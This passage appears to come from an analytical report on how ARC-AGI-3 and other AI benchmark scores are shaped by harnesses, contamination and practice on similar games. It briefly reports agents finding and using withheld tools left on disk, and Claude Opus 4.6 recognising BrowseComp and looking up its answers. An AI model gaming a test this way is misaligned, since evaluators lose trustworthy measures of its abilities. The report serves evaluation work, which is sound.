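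Taking a harness away from a capable agent is also difficult. Wu tried to measure Kepler's contribution by running the same model without Kepler's tools, but had left the tools elsewhere on the same disk. All six agents in the comparison group found them. Three copied the tools into their own folders, and the other three ran them where they were. Wu withdrew the conclusion that the harness's net advantage was roughly zero, and its contribution remains unmeasured. Kepler's planning program also crashed every time an agent called it, through five rounds of experiments, but scores stayed high because the agents wrote replacements. An agent that can write and run code can rebuild much of a missing harness, so a fair comparison has to block access to the old tools and check what the agent built in their place.

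### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the same model on the same tasks and changed only the harness. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's version, which kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. The model also produced about a sixth as many output tokens in OpenAI's version.

The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action. On the next turn, Sol had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again. This would explain both the weak play and the large number of tokens used.

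The record of moves was incomplete too. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 frames would reach that limit. The longest level in the public games has a human baseline of 578 actions, according to Rodionov. Near the end of a 578-action attempt, the conversation would have held less than a tenth of the model's moves.

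The size of the improvement makes OpenAI's diagnosis convincing, but OpenAI reports one combined result for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It also tested only its own model, and a model that writes better notes might lose less when a harness discards its reasoning.

The result does not show that Sol was better than Opus 5, either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol's scores on the two sets differed by 5.5 points, which is most of the 8-point lead.

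### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize made a more complete comparison by testing GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gain from the adapter | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
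|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | +35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | +39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | +45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | +59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | +80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | +61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to vary. Still, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

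The bottom row shows a rise from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter at the "none" setting. If that setting turns hidden reasoning off, the adapter has little reasoning to preserve, so most of the rise would have to come from how it handles the history of the game. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

The adapter cost less at every setting. ARC Prize adds that the adapter was about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens, but it calculated the token saving from only the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved, out of a possible 480 (80 public and semi-private games at six settings). The token saving is therefore weak evidence about the games that were too hard for Astra in the Standard harness.

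Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had done so. Astra's like-for-like score, without the adapter, is 62.7%. The rise of 92 points therefore divides into 55 for the newer model and 37 for the adapter, but this split depends on counting the model change first. If Sol had scored 38% on the semi-private games with the adapter, as it did on the public games with similar settings, counting the adapter first would attribute about 30 points to the adapter and 62 to the newer model. Both splits are correct, and they differ because, under this assumption, the adapter would add more to Astra's score than to Sol's.

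In Faisal's December report, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, 7.6 points more than GPT-6 Astra, and 100% with the Provider Adapter, a gain of 0.1 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20.5 points in the Standard harness and by 2.5 with its own adapter. The adapter scores show that these systems can finish the games, but they are now too close to the maximum to show which model is stronger.

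### Strategies supplied by people

The adapter's features are general, but researchers who know ARC-AGI-3 can build harnesses with strategies for its games. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran these harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. One of them, the Duke University harness, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but made no difference on BP35.

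The Foundation drew two conclusions. The first is that neither the text format nor the API was preventing models from winning. The evidence for this is strong, since both stayed the same while the score on TR87 rose by 97 points. The second is that the performance of specially engineered harnesses on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The examples fit this less well, because the harness evidently did carry over to TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on, though it did not carry over to another new game.

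A more cautious reading is that strategies supplied by people help a great deal on games they happen to fit. The failure on BP35 also reflects the model used. BP35 is hard for people too (only two of 14 testers finished it), and Rodionov's agents later completed it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two games with such extreme results cannot show how the harness would do on average.

Evaluators should read the harness's instructions and tools before crediting the model with a first solve. An instruction to keep a record of every move would help with almost any long task. But a search routine designed for grid puzzles, or advice to look for a reflected copy of the player, solves part of the problem that the game was supposed to test. If the model wins only with that kind of help, the people who wrote the routine or advice deserve part of the credit.

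### Near-perfect scores on the public set

Since July, several teams have reported scores close to 100% with models that did far worse on ARC Prize's leaderboard. NVIDIA (2026) announced such a result for AVO, an agent system it first used to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO keeps a persistent memory, and a supervising component redirects the agent when it stops making progress. With Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions and scored 100%.

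NVIDIA introduced the result as a rise from "a 30% model baseline to 100%". But the 30% comes from the semi-private games, so the two scores differ in task set as well as in harness and reasoning effort setting. Further down, NVIDIA cautions that the two numbers do not directly measure AVO's contribution.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same comparison without the caution. Strands, an open-source toolkit for building agents, gave Opus 5 file and shell tools and a log based on PRO-LONG. It reported a score of 99.95% over 25 games, the same number of games as in the public set, and presented the difference from 30.16% as intelligence that goes unused without a harness.

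Under ARC Prize's conditions, Opus 5 completed five or six of the 25 public games, depending on whether it also beat the one that Sol had already completed. AVO and Strands, also using Opus 5, completed all 25. Differences in effort settings and action limits may explain some of the gap, but a large harness effect remains the most likely reason.

The harness does not have to be elaborate to have this effect. Wu cites a result in which Opus 5, using Anthropic's standard coding agent, Claude Code, scored 96.2% in single runs with an 11-line prompt. Most of the improvement apparently comes from being able to run code and keep files, and AVO's more specialised machinery could add at most four points. This supports Strands' general argument, although its choice of baseline exaggerates the gain.

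Zeng and colleagues reported a score of about 99% with Schema, a more specialised harness. According to Fox and colleagues, it replaces Claude Code's usual tools with twelve of its own. The agent writes a function that predicts the next frame, tests it against past moves and then searches for a winning sequence. The team reran weak games with a second model and kept the better result, so Schema's score is a combined result for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and not a single-run score for either.

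The second chance probably added little at that level. When Wu applied the same rule to an early version of Kepler, it scored 98.30% with the rule and 97.78% without it. The number of actions mattered more. When Fox and colleagues rescored Schema's published runs with a limit of 500 actions per game, the score was 84.4%. Their own harness scored 82.1% under the same limit and used about a quarter of the tokens.

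The harness effect is clearest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because several teams have tested that model on the public games. The Schema figure below comes from the team's announcement, as westurner quoted it in an online forum.

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| Coding agent with an 11-line prompt | 73.7% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
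| Kepler | 95.97% |
| Rodionov's written description | 95.97% |
| Rodionov's simulation with checks | 98.77% |

These runs had different budgets, and Kepler's score comes from replaying finished solutions, so small differences in the table aren't meaningful. But a spread of 85 points is meaningful, and it shows that the same model can look almost incapable or almost perfect on the same games.

With the 11-line prompt, Sol also scored more than 20 points below Opus 5, whereas in Kepler the two models were only four points apart. A strong harness can therefore hide a difference between models that is obvious with a simpler one.

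### A minimal interface or the deployed system

ARC Prize Foundation argues for a minimal interface because it wants to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. A harness written for ARC-AGI-3 adds its developers' intelligence to the score. The Foundation distinguishes between tuning a system to the particular public games and preparing it for games of this type without improving it at anything else. It compares its ideal test to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no tools. A shared interface also makes models from different companies comparable.

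OpenAI replies that a minimal interface is not neutral. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions that few users would encounter. In its view, evaluations always measure a model together with its settings, and the most useful settings to test are the ones people use.

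Human players remember their plan from one key press to the next, so there is good reason to let a model keep its reasoning between actions. But ARC Prize notes, in discussing Astra's runs with PRO-LONG, that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is a good reason to treat scores from coding agents separately.

François Chollet made a similar distinction in a response reported by The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings that were available to all users and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

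This is a sensible rule, though the boundary depends partly on how companies package their products. The Foundation already allowed models to use any tools a provider runs behind its API. If OpenAI had built in automatic compaction, it would have counted as part of the model under the official harness. The Foundation expected outside techniques to move into models this way, and gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique and became part of OpenAI's o1 model.

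Each company's adapter is different software, so moving from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 4 Argon changes both the model and the harness. Adapter scores can show what each company's system can do, but they cannot isolate the models. ARC Prize decided in September to publish both adapter and shared-interface scores, clearly labelled, so readers can choose the one that suits their question. The shared interface is more useful for finding out whether a new model reasons better than an old one. The deployed system is the better starting point for a security test, though even it may understate the danger, since an attacker can build a stronger harness.

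The July first solves need the same treatment. The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. If it had, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the software. Running Sol with the Provider Adapter on the five disputed games, under the same action limit, would test this directly. Ten runs of each game would cost about $9,000 at the rate implied by ARC Prize's spending policy. If Sol won those games regularly, Opus 5 would still have been first under the original conditions, but its wins would no longer be evidence that it was the better reasoner.

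## Checking for solutions the agent already had or looked up

The easiest way to beat a game is to know the winning moves beforehand. For example, ARC Prize Foundation's open-source replay program scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by repeating human moves. It needs no AI model and does no exploring, and it would probably fail if someone moved a single wall.

RHAE penalises wasted actions, and a model that had memorised a winning sequence would waste none, so it would score at least as well as one that worked out the rules. The assessor therefore has to check separately whether the agent could have got a finished solution, either from its training data (which evaluators call contamination) or during the run.

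### Where a finished solution can come from

Human solutions to the public games are online. By April 2026, ARC Prize had published step-by-step recordings of the plays from its human testing, including the 145 complete wins. It had also received nearly a million scorecards from the public games since the preview. A company's web crawler could collect the recordings, the replay program's code or a walkthrough written by a player.

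A written guide may help as much as a list of moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. If manuals like these spread online, later models could absorb them in training and have the same advantage without a guide in the prompt.

Companies also deliberately train on public test tasks. In a November 2025 correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the model on the public training and test tasks of ARC-AGI-1. This was legitimate, because the scores it reported came from semi-private tasks that it had not trained on. But it means nobody can assume that a developer leaves public ARC tasks out of its training data.

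A model's output can show that it has seen a benchmark before. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older ARC puzzles, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours that the numbers in the grids stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's own colour code. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model. It is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show that the model remembered the answer to any particular puzzle.

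### Comparing release dates with training cutoffs

The quickest check is whether the task existed when the developer collected the training data. If it did not, the model cannot have memorised its solution.

For some of the mathematics results in the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic used problems released after the model's stated knowledge cutoff of May 2026. One set came from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, held on 15 and 16 July. Opus 5 wrote four proofs for each of the six problems, without tools, and a panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one proof per problem and gave each full marks. Memorised solutions are not a plausible explanation for this result. For a test of research mathematics drawn from new papers, Anthropic likewise used only the June 2026 problems.

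However, a stated training cutoff is less exact than it looks. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a March 2026 mathematics contest took place after "almost all" of the training data was collected. The company was confident that there was no contamination, but its wording allows for a small amount of later data. Comparing the cutoff with a test's date also won't show whether the test reuses an old problem or whether the agent looked up an answer during the run.

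The dates don't rule out contamination in July's first solves. ARC-AGI-3 launched on 25 March (ARC Prize, 2026), five to ten weeks before Opus 5's cutoff. Three preview games had been available since 17 July 2025 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025), so there was much more time to train on them.

### Searching the training data and changing the questions

A developer can search its training data for copies of the test. Anthropic did this when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had already filtered out training images that closely matched test images. It then searched the training text for exact matches to test items with distinctive answers, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs.

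Exact matching misses paraphrases, translations and answers in another format. For example, an ARC-AGI-3 solution might be written as a list of key presses, Python code or a few sentences of advice. The public recordings would be easier to find, because each game has its own four-character name. But only the developer can search its training data, and Anthropic reports no memorisation check in the ARC-AGI-3 part of the Opus 5 system card.

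A model does not remember everything in its training data, so finding a copy of a solution there does not show that the model relied on memory. To test whether the CharXiv leak had affected scores, Anthropic rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed roughly the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart became one about the second-lowest. A model relying on memory should do worse on the rewritten items, but Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better. Anthropic concluded that contamination probably contributed little to Mythos Preview's score.

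That is reasonable, although all three models improved, which suggests that the rewritten questions were somewhat easier. If so, the drop in difficulty could hide a small benefit from memory. Checking whether one model gained less from the rewriting than the others would be more informative. With only 100 questions, each score also has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so the test can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

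Some tests are too hard to rewrite fairly. Anthropic found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on exam and textbook material, in its training data. Only a few of the questions could be rewritten as equivalent variants, and those were not representative. Anthropic left the benchmark out of the system card, which was better than publishing a score nobody could interpret.

Games are well suited to tests that use altered copies. Swapping the keys, mirroring the board or moving the obstacles would defeat a memorised list of moves, but an agent that had worked out the rules by playing should do almost as well as before. An agent that had read a walkthrough would also pass, because it could apply the remembered rule to the new layout. To detect that kind of memory, a designer has to change the rule itself, for instance by making a piece copy the player's movement instead of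 mirroring it, and see how long the agent keeps following the old rule.

### Comparing answers with the reference solution

When several answers would be correct, a close match to the official one is suspicious. Anthropic used this idea to screen Mythos Preview on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model fixes real problems in open-source software. The original programmers' fixes are often public, so a model may have seen them.

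Anthropic had a Claude model compare every attempted fix with the reference and estimate the probability that the model being tested had memorised the reference. The judge looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or comments with the same unusual wording. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program separately flagged long stretches of matching comments. If any attempt by any of the models looked suspicious, Anthropic removed the problem for all of them and recalculated the scores.

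At its reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column below subtracts the full 3.5 points from each lead, so the leads after filtering were at least this large.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Minimum lead after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
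| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |

Anthropic also repeated the calculation across the whole range of thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.7. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead except at the strictest thresholds, where fewer than about 30 problems remained and the results were unstable.

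The screening found signs of memorisation. As Anthropic loosened the filter and returned flagged problems to the test, the older models' success rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledged that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. In one case, the model worked out, built and tested its own fix, then seemed to recall the official one and reproduced its exact helper functions. That fix combined original work and memory, which a single probability cannot represent well.

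The method can err in both directions. It will not flag a model that remembers the idea behind a fix but writes its own code. A fix that closely matches the reference is usually correct, so the filter tends to remove problems that some model solved, and part of the narrowing may have nothing to do with memory. There is strong evidence that copied code does not explain Mythos Preview's lead. The broader claim that memorisation does not explain it also depends on Anthropic's internal tests, which it says showed similar gains on tasks outside any training data.

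For Fable 5's SWE-bench results, Anthropic refers readers to the screening in the Mythos Preview card, which covers the older model's attempts. A newer model trained on newer data could have memorised different problems, so each release needs its own screening.

Outsiders could make a similar comparison for ARC-AGI-3, using the published human recordings and ARC Prize's replays of the models. A match on a short level would be weak evidence of copying, because every good player may take the same shortest route. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence, because copying would be the most likely reason for an agent to repeat one person's detour into a dead end step for step.

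### Private test sets

Keeping the tasks secret protects against nearly all of these problems. But the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games are not perfectly secret, since a company could in principle store the frames its servers receive during testing and train on them.

Such a leak is unlikely to have given Opus 5 finished solutions. Before July, no Claude model had scored above 1.5% on the semi-private set under ARC Prize's conditions, so any stored logs would have consisted mostly of failed play. A model could have learned from them how the games look, but few winning sequences. Leaks become more likely to supply solutions as ARC Prize tests stronger models, because a winning model's logs contain them.

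A private set also lets assessors compare private and public scores, but the comparison can be hard to interpret. One example is the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of legal tasks from the company Harvey. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion on a checklist.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% | 11.7% |

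The older model did about equally well on both sets, while Opus 5 passed twice as many public tasks as held-out ones. The gap would make sense if Opus 5 had seen the public tasks or been trained on similar ones, but other figures from Anthropic don't fit that explanation. Opus 5 met 93.7% of the individual criteria on the public tasks and 94.1% on the held-out ones, and a model that knew the public answers should have done better on the public criteria too. Anthropic also ran the public tasks in its own harness, while Harvey ran the held-out ones. The gap doesn't prove contamination, but it is a good reason to run both sets in the same harness.

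The gap between public and private ARC-AGI-3 scores is similarly ambiguous. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize attributed the difference to the public games being easier by design, but leaked solutions could produce the same gap. Telling the two causes apart would require knowing whether the gap is larger for a new model than for models trained before the public games came out.

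### Answers found during the run

An agent with web access may look up the answer to a task, even if it wasn't in the agent's training data. BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information online, is especially vulnerable because searching the web is the whole task. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had, in a few cases, worked out which test it was taking and found the test's answers. Those answers were correct, but they were not evidence of the research ability BrowseComp is supposed to measure.

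Developers try to prevent agents from looking up answers by blocking websites and reading transcripts. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam and has another Claude model review every transcript. If the review confirms that an answer came from such a source, the answer counts as wrong. The transcript review is the more important safeguard because a blocklist covers only the sites someone thought to include, but a model reading thousands of long transcripts can also miss things.

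Testing a model without tools shows how much it could have answered from memory. With web access, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp. Without tools or extended reasoning, it scored 24.0%, but some of those responses were long and contained deduction. Among the short responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. A comparable test for a game would show the model only the opening frame and ask for the rules and the winning moves. A correct list of moves would be strong evidence of memorisation, but correct rules would be weaker evidence because some mechanics are common enough to guess.

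ARC Prize tests models without tools, which makes retrieval less likely but doesn't rule it out. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that a model could use its provider's own tools behind the API, where testers cannot see them. If a harness lets agents run code and read files, the assessor should check what was on the disk and whether the agent could reach the internet.

The people judging a result may also not know that a solution has already been published. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems were listed as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who objected that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the announcement. Finding those papers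 was useful, since specialists had overlooked them, but it was a success at literature search rather than mathematics.

Erdős problem 728 was an early contrasting case, from January 2026. GPT-5.2 produced a proof, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, put it into a form that a computer could check. Mathematicians then searched for earlier solutions. According to Terence Tao, they found similar results with similar methods, but not the result itself. The claim that the proof was new rested on this search, since the computer check established only that it was correct. The model may well have learned the methods from its training data, but as far as anyone could tell, there was no finished solution for it to reproduce.

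Unlike problem 728, every ARC-AGI-3 game had already been solved by people. "No model had previously beaten" a game means only that no AI had solved it, so being the first AI to finish does not rule out copying.

### What Opus 5's two results can support

The five first solves show that Opus 5 could complete those games under ARC Prize's conditions, but not that it did so without having seen the solutions. The Foundation's own paper says that evaluating on the public set is "emphatically not a valid measure of progress towards AGI". Yet when ARC Prize announced Opus 5's results, it described the five public-set wins as "demonstrating strong logical reasoning", a conclusion the wins alone are not enough to support.

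Solutions to all 25 public games were online before Opus 5's cutoff, but it finished only five or six of them. A model that had memorised all the published solutions should have finished many more. Opus 5 could still have remembered solutions to a few games. One way to test this is to check whether the games it finished were the ones with the most material online, such as the three from the 2025 preview.

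The published account of Opus 5's play in one game, ar25, also suggests that it had no solution to follow. According to the language model that reviewed the transcript, Opus 5 spent part of one level on elaborate, untested theories before abruptly correcting itself, which an agent following remembered moves would have had no reason to do. But Opus 5 might have remembered roughly what the game was about and worked out only the details, and the account covers only this game.

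The semi-private score of 30.2% is much better evidence that Opus 5 can work out games whose solutions it has not seen. It also makes memorisation less necessary as an explanation for the public wins, since a model that does this well on hidden games could plausibly beat a few public ones without memorised solutions. But it doesn't show how Opus 5 won any particular public game.

ARC Prize Foundation publishes results for individual games only for the public set, so outsiders can examine a first solve in detail only where contamination is hardest to exclude. Testing models on an altered version of ar25 would help address this. If Opus 5 still won after someone changed the layout and the way reflection worked, and older models still failed, its original win would be much harder to attribute to a remembered solution.

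## Checking for practice on similar environments

A model can beat a game it has never seen because it has practised on thousands of similar games, and keeping the test games secret does not prevent this. ARC Prize Foundation calls the result domain-specific overfitting, meaning a high score gained by preparing for a type of test, with little improvement on other kinds of task. The term also covers hand-built harnesses, which an assessor can read and remove. But practice changes the model itself, and outsiders can usually detect it only from how the model performs on other tasks.

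If practice on puzzle games also made a model better at learning unfamiliar software, a first solve that resulted from that practice would reflect a general improvement. The assessor therefore needs to find out whether the model practised and how far any improvement extends to other kinds of task.

### Training on generated lookalikes

The Foundation's paper describes how a developer could train a model on so many tasks of one type that it has little left to work out during the test. The developer has a model generate and solve new tasks in the style of the public ones, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions and repeats the cycle, which can produce millions of tasks.

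Suppose every puzzle in a benchmark combines three rules from a stock of 50. There are 19,600 such combinations, so a million generated puzzles would cover each one about 51 times on average. Even if the private puzzles were kept secret, the model would have practised every combination of rules in them. The loop would be much less useful if the private puzzles drew on rules outside the stock.

Competitors have openly trained on generated puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC, used synthetic data heavily, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) puts its training set at 3.26 million augmented samples. Yet NVARC scored only 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, even though its system also trained on each test task's examples during the test. Training on millions of similar puzzles did not make the private tasks easy for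 a model with at most 4 billion parameters.

The Foundation believes that dense coverage of this kind has helped frontier models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of ARC's colour code as evidence. But the model could have learned the colours without training on generated tasks, from the public puzzles and the code people have written to display and solve them, so this is only weak evidence for the training loop.

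A more direct check would be to replace the numbers with unfamiliar symbols and compare how much each model's score falls. A model that relied on practice with the usual format should lose more points than one that worked out each puzzle from scratch.

For interactive games, the loop needs a way to generate games and a way to confirm that they can be won, and both now exist. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of learning over time, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 games on ARC Prize's engine, each with new mechanics, a level generator and a solver. *Continual-ARC* uses these games for testing, but a developer could use the same method to make training games. This was possible by November, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic did before it released Opus 5 in July.

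### How designers create distance

The Foundation responded to the problem by giving the private ARC-AGI-3 games a broader range of mechanics than the public ones, with limited overlap. It also made most of the games private. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. A developer who generates variations on the public games therefore has less to copy and will miss many of the private mechanics.

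Designers also had to make games that didn't resemble existing video games, and they treated a game that merely scaled up one mechanic as a mistake. Each game has an informal name that might hint at its goal, so the Foundation publishes only a four-character code.

The designers compared games with one another using the program-length test, which rejects a pair if one program solves both games and is at most half as long as two separate programs combined. The table applies the test to two invented games that each take 500 lines of code to solve.

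| Lines the two solutions share | Length of one program for both | Saving on 1,000 lines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | Distinct |
| 300 | 700 | 30% | Distinct |
| 450 | 550 | 45% | Distinct |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | Too alike |

The test is lenient. Two games can share 90% of their solution code and still pass. Pairs whose solutions differ in length are even harder to reject. If the solutions take 400 and 600 lines, the test rejects the pair only if a joint program takes 500 lines or fewer. Such a program would also solve the second game, so the 600-line solution must have been longer than necessary. With the shortest possible programs, the test would reject a pair only when one program solved both games with no additions. Real programs are rarely that short, so the test may reject somewhat more pairs in practice.

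Passing the test therefore rules out near-duplicates, but a model that had practised on one game could still have a large advantage on another. Comparing the private games with a developer's training games would be more useful, but nobody can easily do this because the Foundation and the developers each keep their games secret.

Games with new mechanics also keep the same format. Every ARC-AGI-3 game uses the same grid, colours and few controls, so practice with these could help on all 135 games. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of discovery games in text, gives a sense of how much the format matters. Its creators converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games into short text strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. In March, the preview version of that model had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games.

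The two results are not directly comparable, because the games and the harness differ and the text versions lose some of the spatial logic. Still, they suggest that a large part of that model's difficulty was in reading the grids rather than discovering rules. If so, a developer could raise a model's score considerably by training it to read grids, without making it better at discovering rules.

### The dispute over Opus 5

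The suspicion that Opus 5 had practised on similar environments came mainly from its results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5% to 30.2%.

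Ning said that Opus 5 instantly grasped a conventional game but lost to Opus 4.8 on one with a less familiar combination of rules. He said this was consistent with training on data specific to the genre, but acknowledged that Witness could not identify what data Anthropic had used.

Gregory Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results did not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. He said the weak result might be an isolated regression, and that the conventional game might not test novelty because its mechanics were familiar. Opus 5 had also improved on Witness as a whole, so judging how broad the gain was would require detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

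Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3. He expected that developers would train hardest for the most prominent test of interactive reasoning, and that the ability would spread as researchers added harder cases. He compared this to coding, where models first saturated simple benchmarks such as HumanEval, then did well in frequently updated competitions, and later worked as coding agents.

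By the end, the two men disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Both accepted that Opus 5 had also improved outside ARC-AGI-3, but they differed over whether its much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 needed a special explanation.

The scoring could account for part of the jump in score. Under RHAE and the limit of five times the human action count, an agent that needs 5.1 times the human count on every level scores zero, and one that needs 1.8 times the human count scores 31%. A model that became about three times as efficient could therefore go from zero to roughly Opus 5's score. The same improvement would look much smaller on a test that gave more credit for partial progress.

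The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Decoder pointed out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. But three of the games had been online since July 2025, and Opus 4.8 came out more than two months after the full launch. Anthropic could therefore have begun preparing earlier models too, although it had more time to prepare Opus 5.

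The one game on which Opus 5 did worse is very weak evidence. If the two models were equally good at unfamiliar games, Opus 5 would lose about half of them. Losing nine or more out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since it would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. However, Ning's explanation requires only that Opus 5 improved less on unfamiliar games than on familiar ones, not that it is worse at them.

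Settling whether practice explains the gain would require results from both models on every Witness game, over several runs. Someone who had not seen the scores would also need to rate how familiar each game's mechanics were. If practice explains the gain, the gain should be smaller on games with less familiar mechanics. Anthropic could also disclose whether it trained Opus 5 on interactive puzzles. That would show whether the model had practised, but measuring the effect would require a version trained without those puzzles, which only Anthropic could make.

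### Other unfamiliar games

Another way to test for practice is to use a game released after the model's training cutoff. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Sol could not have memorised the challenge, but the game is a sequel to Slay the Spire, which Sol had also beaten and which many people have written about online. The demonstration is good evidence that Sol can handle new content in a familiar genre, but it is little evidence of how Sol would do in an unfamiliar one.

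Older games can be useful if models show no sign of having memorised the answers. Migdał and Grabowski, in *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, ran several July models on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The game is seven years old, but they saw no sign in the traces that the models had memorised the solutions. The models could still have been trained on descriptions of how the game works, so the traces are better evidence against memorised answers than against familiarity with the genre.

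In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, derekjames reported that Opus 5 was also the first model to finish a text-based dungeon, a task outside the ARC format. Fable 5 had worked out the dungeon's rotating room in two of three trials but never finished the dungeon. This suggests an improvement that extends beyond coloured grids, but the developer had adjusted the harness the night before Opus 5's win. Running Fable 5 in the new harness would show whether the change of model was responsible.

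Obscure games test whether a model can learn a game its developer had little reason to train for. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game about exploring a wilderness, 10 or 30 times in a row. Epoch AI gave them the rulebook, a card database and a map, encouraged them to take notes, and told them that only the final 20% of playthroughs would count. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. The models scored far lower and barely improved with practice.

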